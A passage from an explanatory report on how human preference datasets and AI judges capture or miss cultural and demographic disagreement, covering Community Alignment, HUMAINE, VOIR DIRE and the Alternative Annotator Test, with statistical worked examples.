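| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Adding 20 more models made little difference compared with asking one model for varied answers. Zhang and colleagues tested four methods, four values and two sizes of Llama, and the varied answers beat the 21-model answers in 31 of the 32 combinations. Across the three methods that retrain the model, the average win rate was 75% with varied answers and 56% with answers from 21 models.

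In this experiment, the same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, with no human raters. That would be a serious flaw in a test of whether the chatbot had improved. It matters less here because the experiment tested whether training could pick up a consistent preference from the available candidate answers. If even a rater with one perfectly consistent preference can't use ordinary candidate answers to teach a model to be more traditional, real raters with mixed motives have little chance of doing so.

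The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the new method is weaker for other kinds of preference, because they measured success only on the two axes of the cultural map. The candidate replies are also only as varied as the model can make them, and its version of a traditional reply may be a caricature. A religious rater who rejects a clumsy sermon may still want a reply that mentions faith, but the label will count against religious replies in general.

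### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. An earlier version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, from 2025, reports almost 200,000 comparisons. The researchers later added a second wave of ratings, aimed at groups the first had missed.

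About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English (French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi), compared with 1% in PRISM. Raters chose the best of four answers, then continued the conversation for up to three more turns. In the opening turn, three answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was Llama's ordinary reply. In later turns, all four were varied. Raters also explained their choice in words for 44% of the comparisons, and these explanations can reveal a wish that none of the four answers met.

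The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. That gives researchers much more information about each person than PRISM, where the median was six conversations and 19 comparisons.

At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap lets researchers see whether people disagree about the same answers. In PRISM, by contrast, each person rated answers to their own prompts. Ten raters are enough to find prompts that divide people, but not to measure the split precisely. If six of ten choose the same answer, the standard error of that 60% is about 15 percentage points.

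The researchers also kept sensitive subjects out of these shared prompts by telling Llama, which generated them, to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech and mental health, among other topics. Raters could raise such subjects in their own conversations, but those prompts don't have the same overlap between raters. The dataset's best evidence of disagreement therefore comes from less sensitive topics, on which people are less likely to disagree.

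Its raters are less representative than the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. All the raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted explanations in English to check their quality. Among the Indian raters, 69% were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had at least a post-secondary qualification. Raters over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

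The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's users of generative AI by age and gender, and its national population by ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education. They warn against treating it as fully representative. Hindi speakers who know no English are missing from both the full dataset and the subset, and reweighting the existing raters cannot supply their views.

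### Native speakers and borrowed preferences

Collecting ratings from native speakers is slow and expensive, so developers have looked for ways to produce multilingual preference data automatically. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) describes one such method and uses it to train a chatbot in 23 languages, spoken by about half the world's population. The chatbot won 54.4% of comparisons with Aya 23 8B, then the leading multilingual model of its size. Preference training in some languages also improved answers in others.

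That transfer makes sense for qualities that people want in any language, such as a clear reply that answers the question, but it is less likely to help with local customs. Suppose an English-speaking rater is shown two answers about how much to give at a Japanese wedding, and prefers the one that suggests 40,000 yen because the answer is friendly and well organised. Japanese guests avoid that amount because a word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". If the developer translates the answers and keeps the label, the Japanese reward model will learn to score the embarrassing advice higher.

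Translated prompts can also be unsuited to the country where they are used. The translators for the YouGov survey left out a few that made little sense abroad, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT. Removing those prompts doesn't add the questions that people in Brazil or India would have asked instead.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Their dataset has 3,490 questions on topics such as social norms, literature and everyday cultural knowledge, with about 31,700 rated answers, roughly nine per question. Training on a modest amount of this data improved several models' cultural awareness more than training on larger sets of general preference data.

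This is good evidence that a small, targeted dataset can beat a large general one. It is weaker evidence that native raters themselves made the difference, because the two kinds of data differed in their questions as well as their raters. General data may contain hardly any questions about Japanese weddings. To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher could train two models on the same questions and answers about Japan, one with labels from Japanese raters and the other with labels from English speakers who read a translation. If the results were similar, the choice of questions would explain most of the benefit.

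Guo and colleagues also found that models with more cultural ability at the start gained more from the training, which left gaps between models from different regions. This fits the argument about the limited range of answers offered to raters. Preference labels can train a model to use the information it already has about Japanese customs more often, but they are a poor way to add a custom that was missing from its earlier training.

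### Seventy-seven countries and one guideline

*HelpSteer3-Preference* looks far more diverse than Community Alignment by number of countries. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), all at the chip company NVIDIA, gathered preferences from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions. The published list seems to count Britain and Greece twice each, under different codes, so the real number is probably 75.

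The dataset contains 40,476 pairs of answers in four parts: general requests, science, programming and multilingual conversations. The multilingual part covers 13 languages besides English, and Chinese makes up 30% of it. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other.

Although the raters came from many countries, 85% of those in the general part, which is the largest, were in three English-speaking countries, the United States (57.3%), Britain (16.9%) and Canada (10.8%). If the company assigned people to pairs at random, all three raters on a panel would come from those countries 61% of the time. The programming raters were more spread out, with 25.3% in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt.

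The multilingual raters came from many more places, but each judged answers in a language they knew, so Korean conversations went to Korean speakers and Polish ones to Polish speakers. That is the right way to judge the quality of Korean and Polish, but it can't show whether Koreans and Poles would disagree about the same answer. No pair in the dataset has more than five raters, so none can have judgments from more than five countries.

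The instructions also gave raters less room for personal taste. All raters followed broadly the same guidelines, with some additions for programming and for languages, and the researchers encouraged them to check facts online. Community Alignment instead told raters to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Shared guidelines make sense for comparing the accuracy of answers or the quality of code, because a factual error or a bug doesn't depend on the rater's country. But the guidelines are meant to make people from different countries judge alike, so the resulting agreement can't show that they would agree without them.

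Wang and colleagues then removed much of the remaining disagreement. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings that were closest together. They dropped the pair entirely if those three were still far apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Agreement among the remaining ratings was very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. (This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

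The researchers give this filtering as one reason for the high figure, and its effect can be large. If five people each flipped a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The real scale has more steps, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

The filter can also erase a real difference between groups. If three American raters call answer A better and two Indian raters call answer B better, only the American votes count towards the final label. The pair then looks unanimous, but India still appears in the list of raters' countries.

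One difference between the parts of the dataset remained. Raters in the three English parts tended to call one answer clearly better, while those in the multilingual part more often gave verdicts close to a tie. This difference is not necessarily cultural, because Scale AI managed all the English raters and another firm, Translated, managed the multilingual ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

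The two groups also produced reward models that differed in how much answer length affected their scores. In a test with short answers, the model trained on the English parts scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one 84.6% of the time, and the multilingual model did so 84.7% of the time. When the incorrect answer was made longer, these rates fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual one. The firms, prompts and languages differed as well as the raters' backgrounds, so we can't tell from these results whether raters outside the English-speaking world care less about length.

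## A model ranking built from a stratified US and UK sample

A panel can include people from many countries without being representative of any of them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models based on comparisons by 23,404 people. It covers only the United States and Britain, but its designers set out to recruit people from 22 demographic groups and then adjusted the results to match the two populations.

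All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants. Prolific sells access to study participants, and its *Beyond Technical Evals* lists AI labs among HUMAINE's intended users. The company therefore benefits from any finding that rankings need carefully recruited raters. But it has released the data, so outsiders can check the results.

### Recruiting by group

Stratified recruitment sets a target for each group instead of taking whoever signs up. HUMAINE's groups were three age bands and four ethnic categories in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. One person, such as a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, could belong to several groups. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, enough to study even supporters of small parties.

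Participants chose their own topics and talked to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or called a tie on five criteria: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and overall performance. The task took about 15 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to have mattered much.

Both models received every message the participant typed. This kept the comparison fair, but if a participant asked about a point that only model A had raised, model B had to answer a question that made little sense in its own conversation.

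### Ties and small groups

Twenty-eight models form 378 possible pairs, so a group with 2,200 comparisons has only about six per pair. To get usable rankings from so few, Petrova and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model to all the groups at once.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. Davidson's extension adds one:

P(A wins) = e^d / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−d / Z

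Here d is A's advantage over B, ν controls how common ties are, and Z = e^d + e^−d + ν makes the three probabilities add up to 1. If ν is zero, this is the ordinary model, with d equal to half the difference in scores.

When d is 0.2 and ν is 0.22, A wins 54% of comparisons, B wins 36% and 10% are ties. Raising ν to 3.75 changes these shares to 21%, 14% and 65%. A wins 60% of the decisive comparisons in both cases, so a high tie rate doesn't change the estimated advantage, but it does make the estimate less precise, because 1,000 comparisons contain about 350 decisive votes instead of 900.

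The advantage also depends on who is rating:

d = difference in overall skill + (difference in age, ethnicity and politics adjustments) / √3

The model estimates these adjustments by partial pooling, which allows large age adjustments if age groups disagree consistently and shrinks them towards zero otherwise. Unlike the DICES analysis, this one pools the demographic groups themselves, so an odd result in one group is less likely to be mistaken for a real difference.

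The formula assumes that the adjustments add together. Petrova and colleagues tested this by checking how often people with different combinations of traits called ties. In Britain, the tie rate for one combination of ethnicity and politics differed by 8.5 percentage points from the sum of the separate effects. But the smallest of these combinations, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations, so its tie rate of around 11% has a standard error of about six points. The test also covers only ties, so it can't show whether people with particular combinations of traits prefer particular models.

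### Weighting the sample to match the population

Recruiting similar numbers of people from every group makes small groups measurable, but it gives them too much influence on the overall average. Post-stratification corrects this by weighting each group according to its share of the population.

Suppose that 70% of a sample is under 40, compared with 50% of the population. Model A is the choice of 60% of the younger people and 40% of the older ones. The raw result is

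0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

and the corrected result is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%

A's apparent lead came entirely from the excess of young people. Weighting corrects for this but makes the estimate less precise, because each older person now counts more than twice as much as each younger one. A sample of 1,000 people weighted this way is about as precise as a sample of 840 recruited in the right proportions.

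Weighting can't supply the views of a group that nobody sampled, such as the Hindi speakers missing from Community Alignment. It also relies on participants resembling the rest of their group, which is doubtful for an online panel. Suppose only a fifth of older people are like the older volunteers, and the other four-fifths prefer A 60% of the time. The true figure is then 56% for older people and 58% for the whole population. The raw result of 54% was four points too low, and the weighted result of 50% is eight points too low because weighting gave more influence to unusual volunteers.

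HUMAINE's weights cover age, ethnicity and politics, but not gender, education or income. Petrova and colleagues describe them as census weights, although neither country's census records party support. The political weights must therefore come from another source, such as polls, which have their own sampling problems.

### Gemini first, with age differences below it

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A DeepSeek model came second, followed by a group of models from Mistral and xAI that were too close to rank. The 95.6% figure accounts for the limited number of comparisons, but not for the possibility that Prolific's participants differ from other people.

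The ranking also reflects a particular point in time. It had grown to 54 models by July 2026, according to *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026). Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which uses data up to June, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth.

Model rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second among young people and tenth among those over 55.

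Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because a tiny change in score can move a model several places when many models have similar scores. Chance would also reorder closely matched models. But both problems affect the rankings by ethnic and political group too, so they don't easily explain why age stands out. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the first release of the results, noted that the group differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

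As with PRISM's cultural zones, the age gap may partly reflect what people talked about rather than their tastes, because the statistical model does not control for topic.

### Small differences that reorder a ranking

In the later report from Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in their optional comments. The report describes this more broadly, as 1% of how people judge. The link between demographics and people's style of judging was similarly weak, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

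Weak effects on individuals can still reorder a ranking. Suppose that 52% of younger people prefer model A to model B and 52% of older people prefer B. Knowing someone's age would let you guess their choice correctly only 52% of the time, but with enough votes, A would reliably rank above B among younger people and below it among older people. In the larger dataset, for example, DeepSeek models ranked on average three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, and Claude Opus models ranked three to four places higher in Britain.

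Prolific found that knowing a rater's past behaviour clearly improved predictions of whether that person would call a tie, but hardly helped predict which model would win. Older people also called ties somewhat more often. In the original study, the tie rate for overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those over 55.

### What ties on safety mean

Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. The models may have been about equally safe, but Prolific's 2025 release also suggests that the question often didn't apply. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, but sport, technology and cooking were also popular. A participant comparing two pasta recipes has little reason to prefer either model's ethics, and the form had no option for saying that the question didn't apply.

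Suppose safety was irrelevant in 60% of conversations and everyone called a tie in those. The overall tie rate would reach 65% if people called ties in only 12.5% of the remaining conversations, which is close to the tie rate for overall winner. The high tie rate is therefore compatible with strong preferences about safety when it is relevant. Adding a "not applicable" option would show how often it is irrelevant.

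The decisive votes are hard to interpret too. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation in people's answers to the five questions. Someone who liked one model may have marked it as better on everything, including safety. But in about 17% of decisive comparisons, people preferred the losing model on at least one question. The cases where they trusted the losing model more were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, where people had more reason to think about trust separately.

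The top-ranked model for trust has also changed. xAI's Grok 3 had a small lead in the 2025 release, while Petrova and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro led on every question. Their paper is inconsistent about this, because a later passage ranks DeepSeek first on communication style.

HUMAINE's trust ranking is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot is safest. If one conversation in 500 produced dangerous advice, the average would barely change, even if the user recognised the danger. The researchers recommend separate tests with sensitive topics and high-stakes requests, which would be closer to the approach of DICES and DIVE.

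### When the average is right but a group loses

A perfectly weighted average can still go against a minority's preference, just as a majority vote on safety can. If 70% of a group that is 12% of the population prefers model B, but 55% of the other 88% prefers model A, then A wins with 52% overall.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, reanalysed HUMAINE's votes by ethnic group to look for pairs of models whose order reversed between groups. They did the same by prompt language for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can compare two unnamed chatbots and vote. For LMArena's five most divisive pairs, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time. The other pairs were less divisive, and some reversals in small groups could be due to chance.

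The researchers calculated a "lottery" instead of a ranking, giving each model a probability of being chosen. The standard version finds a mix that no single model beats on average in the pooled votes. On LMArena, it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second version maximises the win rate in whichever group does worst, and spread the probability across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. In both datasets, the second version improved results for the worst-served groups and modestly reduced them for the best-served ones.

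A chatbot company can see which language a user is writing in and choose a model accordingly, so it wouldn't need to assign models at random. The lottery is more useful as a warning that the top model in a pooled ranking may not be best for everyone.

### Volunteers and recruited raters

Petrova and colleagues criticise public voting sites because their users select themselves. Prolific's participants also chose to sign up, but the company knows who they are and can fill each demographic group. The two kinds of rater usually rate different answers, so it is hard to tell whether they want different things from a chatbot.

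*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared votes from Chatbot Arena with two sets of ratings by recruited people, PRISM and MultiPref. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts rated the same pairs of answers. For each pair in all three datasets, an AI model decided which answer showed more of a trait, such as politeness. The researchers then measured how often people had preferred that answer, using a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%.

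The table shows their kappa values converted to percentages. Each figure is the share of votes for the answer with more of the trait, counting only pairs in which the AI model detected a difference.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longer | 58% | 64% | 68% |
| More polite | 51% | 63% | 71% |
| More ethical considerations | 49% | 64% | 66% |
| Less harmful information | 34% | 69% | 67% |
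| Refuses to answer | 13% | 34% | 59% |

Arena voters were indifferent to politeness and usually chose the more harmful answer when the two differed in harm, but only about 6% of arena pairs and 12% of PRISM pairs differed in this way. The AI model's labels are also imperfect. In a check of 101 pairs, the model chose the same answer as two of the researchers 88% of the time on average across ten traits.

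The datasets differ in too many other ways to show that volunteers care less about harm than recruited raters do. Most PRISM conversations concerned values or controversial subjects, and the models were instructed to be brief, while arena users asked whatever they liked. The two datasets also used different models. The paired answers differed in how much bold or italics they used in 60% of arena pairs but only 2% of PRISM pairs, so PRISM participants rarely had a chance to show whether they liked such formatting.

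The rating task also differed, as arena users voted while PRISM participants gave scores. Both groups judged answers to their own prompts, whereas MultiPref's raters judged answers to prompts from earlier datasets, including one built to test harmlessness. People who have just asked a question are likely to resent a refusal, while someone reading a stranger's dangerous request may approve of one. This could explain why only MultiPref's raters favoured refusals, but not why PRISM participants preferred less harmful answers and arena voters didn't.

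MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison because its experts and non-experts rated the same pairs. The experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time and the non-experts about 69%. That gap is much smaller than most in the table, which suggests that prompts and answers account for part of the differences between datasets. But both groups were recruited, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of volunteering. Researchers could measure that by showing the same stored conversations to arena visitors and a recruited panel, with neither group rating its own prompts.

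### Empathy and moral advice

Raters may disagree because of personality differences that demographic groups don't capture. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, studied more than 1,300 comparisons of AI advice on personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money you can't spare. The raters had filled in a questionnaire measuring how well they understood other people's feelings and how strongly they shared them.

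Llama 3 70B ranked fifth of nine models overall but in the top two among raters with high empathy scores. Qwen1.5 110B ranked in the top two among raters with low empathy scores. Raters described Llama's advice as emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations and Qwen's in 58%, so the more empathetic raters may have been responding to Llama's tone.

The samples are small for ranking nine models. The researchers compared one reference model with each of the others, which leaves about 160 comparisons per model. Splitting the raters into high-empathy and low-empathy groups reduces that to about 80 per group, giving each win rate a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

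The national comparison is much weaker. Qwen's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but the sample included only 26 Americans, compared with 181 Britons. If the Americans did a proportionate share of the work, they supplied about 20 comparisons per model, with a standard error of 11 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to greater empathy among the British raters, but their figures show higher average scores among the Americans.

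Prolific is now giving HUMAINE participants questionnaires on psychology, decision-making and attitudes to AI. It hopes the answers will predict how readily a person calls a tie and which qualities they weigh most, and its modest target is to predict these better than demographics do. It doesn't necessarily expect the answers to improve predictions of which model someone will choose.

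## American and Chinese raters, and AI judges in their place

HUMAINE's American and British raters ranked some chatbots differently, but two small groups of American and Chinese raters disagreed far more about images. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected the image ratings for a benchmark called VOIR DIRE, then had six AI models rate the same images to find out whose opinions an AI judge reproduces.

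### Two pools that each agreed internally

VOIR DIRE has 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half showing American subjects and half showing mainland Chinese ones. An image generator made them in matched pairs, such as an American and a Chinese celebratory meal. Both images in a pair came with the same question, which asked for an opinion. Opinions can differ by culture. Convenience-store food, for instance, may suggest low quality to an American and a fresh, reliable meal to someone in China.

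Five American and five Chinese raters scored the images from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, much higher than in DICES or DIVE. But the correlation between the two groups' scores was −0.12. Their scores for the same image differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 for Chinese food. Both groups could easily tell which culture an image showed, so confusion about the content doesn't explain the gap.

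The correlation was negative because each pool preferred its own culture's images. The American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while the Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Within groups of similar images, the correlation was weak but positive, from 0.04 to 0.39, so the pools weren't ranking Chinese dishes in opposite orders.

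High agreement among five raters doesn't show that they represent their country. All ten raters were aged 24 to 30, knew both cultures well, and came from university-linked social media groups. Lee and colleagues expect that raters who knew only one culture would have disagreed more. The 95% range for the correlation, −0.20 to −0.04, covers only the uncertainty from sampling 626 images, not the chance that five other Americans would have had different tastes.

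### Response style

Researchers have to consider response style before treating a difference in scores as a difference in opinion. Response style is a person's habit of using certain parts of a scale whatever the question. Some people favour the extremes, some stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement.

These habits vary between countries. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed 57 seven-point questions answered by more than 5,000 high school students. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in the United States and Canada, and US students used the extremes most. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found a stronger tendency to agree in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

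Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, warn that a country's average scores can reflect how people use the rating scale as well as their opinions. But Chen and colleagues found that differences in scale use were small and generally didn't change how the countries compared on individual questions.

Simple response styles can't produce VOIR DIRE's −0.12. Suppose that two pools have the same opinions, but one gives scores of 1, 3 and 5 where the other gives 2, 3 and 4. The scores differ, yet their correlation is exactly 1. In general,

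correlation(X, a + bY) = correlation(X, Y), if b is positive

Adding a constant a to every score changes the average but not how the scores vary together. Multiplying every score by a positive constant b multiplies the covariance and the standard deviation by b, so b cancels out of the correlation.

According to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of measurement problems in health research, extreme responding can lower correlations. But response habits that preserve the order of a pool's scores can't turn agreement into a negative correlation.

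Nor can random error explain much of the gap. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the average of n raters has a reliability of

n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

That gives 0.97 for the five Americans and 0.93 for the five Chinese raters. If the two groups had held the same opinions, their average scores would have correlated at about √(0.97 × 0.93), or 0.95.

Response style may still have affected the size of the gaps. The Americans' preference for their own culture's images looks more than twice as strong as the Chinese raters' preference for theirs, and part of that difference could come from Americans being more willing to give a 1 or a 5. But stretching or shifting the scale can't reverse which set of images a group prefers.

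### Images chosen to divide people

The researchers deliberately looked for disagreement, so the −0.12 doesn't describe how Americans and Chinese people judge ordinary images. They discarded questions that people from both cultures would answer alike, such as whether a navy suit is appropriate for a law firm. They also excluded an image of a cup of instant noodles after both pools of raters gave it similar scores in a pilot.

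The final set has 227 images that both pools scored 4 or higher and 39 that both scored 2 or lower. The other 360, or 58%, count as contested. Some of these differences could be mild, since an image scored 3.8 by one pool and 4.2 by the other would qualify.

The way images are selected for a benchmark can make disagreement look much more common than it is. If the pools disagreed about only 100 of 1,000 ordinary images, they would also disagree about roughly 58% of a benchmark made up of those 100 and 74 of the others.

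Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 60 real photographs and found a correlation of 0.06, the same as for the matching generated images. The image generator is therefore unlikely to have caused the disagreement. But the photographs showed subjects from the benchmark, so those subjects had been through the same selection.

### AI judges that rarely give low scores

The six AI judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from US companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each rated every image under ten different prompts, for a total of 37,560 ratings.

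The AI judges rarely gave low scores. Depending on the model, 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2, while the American pool scored 213 of the 626 images (34%) that low. On those 213 images, the models gave a 1 or a 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

They were also closer to the Chinese pool overall, almost entirely because of the Chinese images:

| Images | Average error against US pool | Average error against Chinese pool |
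|---|---:|---:|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Lee and colleagues call this a second failure, a default to one culture's norm, but the first failure could produce much the same pattern. If Americans score a dish 2 and Chinese raters score it 4, a judge that gives everything a 4 will match the Chinese score and miss the American score by two points, even though it isn't biased toward either culture.

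The researchers argue that a real default remains, because most AI judges stayed closer to the Chinese pool on Chinese images even when told to answer as Americans. But that instruction only partly corrected the judges' shortage of low scores. On images that Americans had scored 2 or lower, the most effective American prompts produced low scores only 22% to 27% of the time. This shortage could also explain the remaining lean toward the Chinese pool.

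All six models' scores also correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's scores than with the American pool's, and uniform shifts in scores don't affect correlations. But the models scored American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones. A judge that scores the two sets almost alike will correlate poorly with the American pool, whose scores depended heavily on the culture shown. So the judges didn't mark down the Chinese images as heavily as the American raters did, but this doesn't prove that they applied a Chinese standard.

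The developer's country made little difference. Models from both countries were closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images, the US models only slightly less so. A company therefore can't get ratings like those of American raters simply by choosing an American model.

### Personas and example ratings

Eight of the ten prompts gave the model a persona, such as a typical American or a young person who regularly uses Chinese social media. Lee and colleagues then added five example images, one for each human score from 1 to 5. The examples came from either the American or the Chinese pool.

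The table shows where the judges' scores for Chinese images fell between the two pools, with −1 matching the Chinese pool and +1 the American one:

| Prompts | No examples | With examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| All ten prompts | −0.35 | −0.40 to −0.44 |
| American personas only | −0.20 | −0.30 to −0.37 |

American personas moved the judges towards the American pool, but only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13. Adding detail to the persona or changing the prompt's language had little effect.

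Adding the examples made the problem worse. The judges gave more 5s to Chinese images but not more 1s or 2s, and which pool had supplied the scores made little difference. Five examples may be too few. They show a model that every score is available, but not which Chinese dishes Americans dislike or why. Training a judge on several hundred of one pool's ratings and testing it on new images would show whether the problem is a lack of information.

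### A judge that doesn't tire

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists freedom from fatigue among the advantages of AI judges. If a company sends each item to the model separately, the 5,000th rating can't depend on the 4,999 before it. That removes both the drift that Thomas and colleagues found at Bing and the influence of neighbouring items. Errors that the model makes every time remain, and these may include shortcuts learned from tired people's labels.

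Companies usually check an AI judge by measuring its agreement with people, which has no definite meaning until someone says which people. No judge could have matched both VOIR DIRE pools. If two pools' scores correlate at ρ, the highest correlation a judge can have with both at once is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

When the American and Chinese pools' ratings correlate at −0.12, no AI judge can have a correlation above 0.66 with both. A judge that reached 0.90 with the American pool couldn't exceed 0.32 with the Chinese one. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement with each pool separately.

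### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to decide whether an AI judge can replace human raters on a particular task. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the AI and that rater match the remaining raters on each item. It then checks whether the AI did at least as well as the omitted rater across all the items, with an allowance for AI's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests, the AI passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

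The allowance can decide the result. Suppose the AI and an expert are compared on 100 items, and the AI matches the panel better than the expert on 20, worse on 25, and equally well on 55. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI counts as beating that expert (p ≈ 0.014), even though it lost more often than it won. With similar results against two other experts, the AI would pass.

In the original experiments, at least one of six models passed the test on nine of ten datasets. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts compared chatbot conversations. The six models, which include GPT-4o, are now old, so their failure is weak evidence about current models.

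The test assumes that the panel's collective answer is close to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the test counts exact matches, the ideal judge always gives the panel's majority answer. Treating the majority as correct makes sense for identifying a skin lesion but less sense for questions of taste.

For example, a panel might have four American raters and one Chinese rater. The Americans give every Chinese dish a 2, and the Chinese rater gives every one a 4. A judge that always gives a 2 ties with each American and beats the Chinese rater, so it passes. A judge that always gives a 4 loses to every American and fails. With four Chinese raters and one American, the results would reverse.

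Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving more weight to minority views on subjective tasks. They also recommend testing a judge separately in each setting where it will be used.

The small number of items helps limit fatigue. At two minutes each, 100 items take a rater less than three and a half hours, which a company can easily spread over several days. It should do so, because if tired raters all mark doubtful answers "safe", an AI judge that does the same will pass.

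### How far this applies to text

There is some evidence that an AI judge rating chatbot conversations can pass a test for replacing human raters when compared with a whole panel, but fail it when compared with one group. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the test that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than about 10%.

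Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. In simulations with two groups of raters, judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed a much smaller group rarely did.

Omar and colleagues also tried the test on the second part of DICES, in which US raters rated the safety of a chatbot's replies. Four AI judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters, and one of them also failed in two more groups.

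These failures were narrow, and with 13 groups some could be due to chance. The data also included the 19 people whom the DICES team had removed for poor work. Judging by the group sizes before and after the removal, none of the 19 was Latino, and agreement was highest among Latino raters. The judges may have failed on the Latino group because careless ratings made the other groups easier to match, not because the judges misunderstood Latino views. Repeating the test without those 19 people would help show which explanation is right.

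The size of the split in VOIR DIRE shouldn't be applied to text, because people from most cultures would judge many of a chatbot's factual claims and much of its advice the same way. They are more likely to disagree over answers about manners, family or religion, which are only part of what people ask about.

The shortage of low scores could also affect text ratings but, like leniency in human raters, it should matter less when a judge chooses between two answers. A cultural default could still affect that choice. To measure such a default, researchers could show several hundred ordinary chatbot answers to at least 50 raters in each country, without selecting answers likely to divide them, and compare an AI judge's choices with those of each country's raters.

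## Planning a rating study: workload, recruitment and cost

Even with 50 raters in each country, a study's organisers still have to decide how much work to give each rater. If the number of ratings is fixed, adding raters shortens everyone's sessions and draws judgments from more people, but the organisers must recruit, train and check every extra person.

### Twenty raters or two hundred

Suppose that raters score one chatbot's answers on a 100-point scale. Some are harsher than others, so their personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Everything else that makes a single rating unpredictable adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. If R raters share N ratings equally, the standard error of the chatbot's average score is

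√(10² / R + 20² / N)

The table applies this to 12,000 ratings. It assumes that each rating takes two minutes and costs 50 cents (a wage of $15 an hour), and that recruiting, training and checking each rater costs $30.

| Raters | Ratings each | Hours each | Standard error | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 600 | 20 | 2.2 points | $6,600 |
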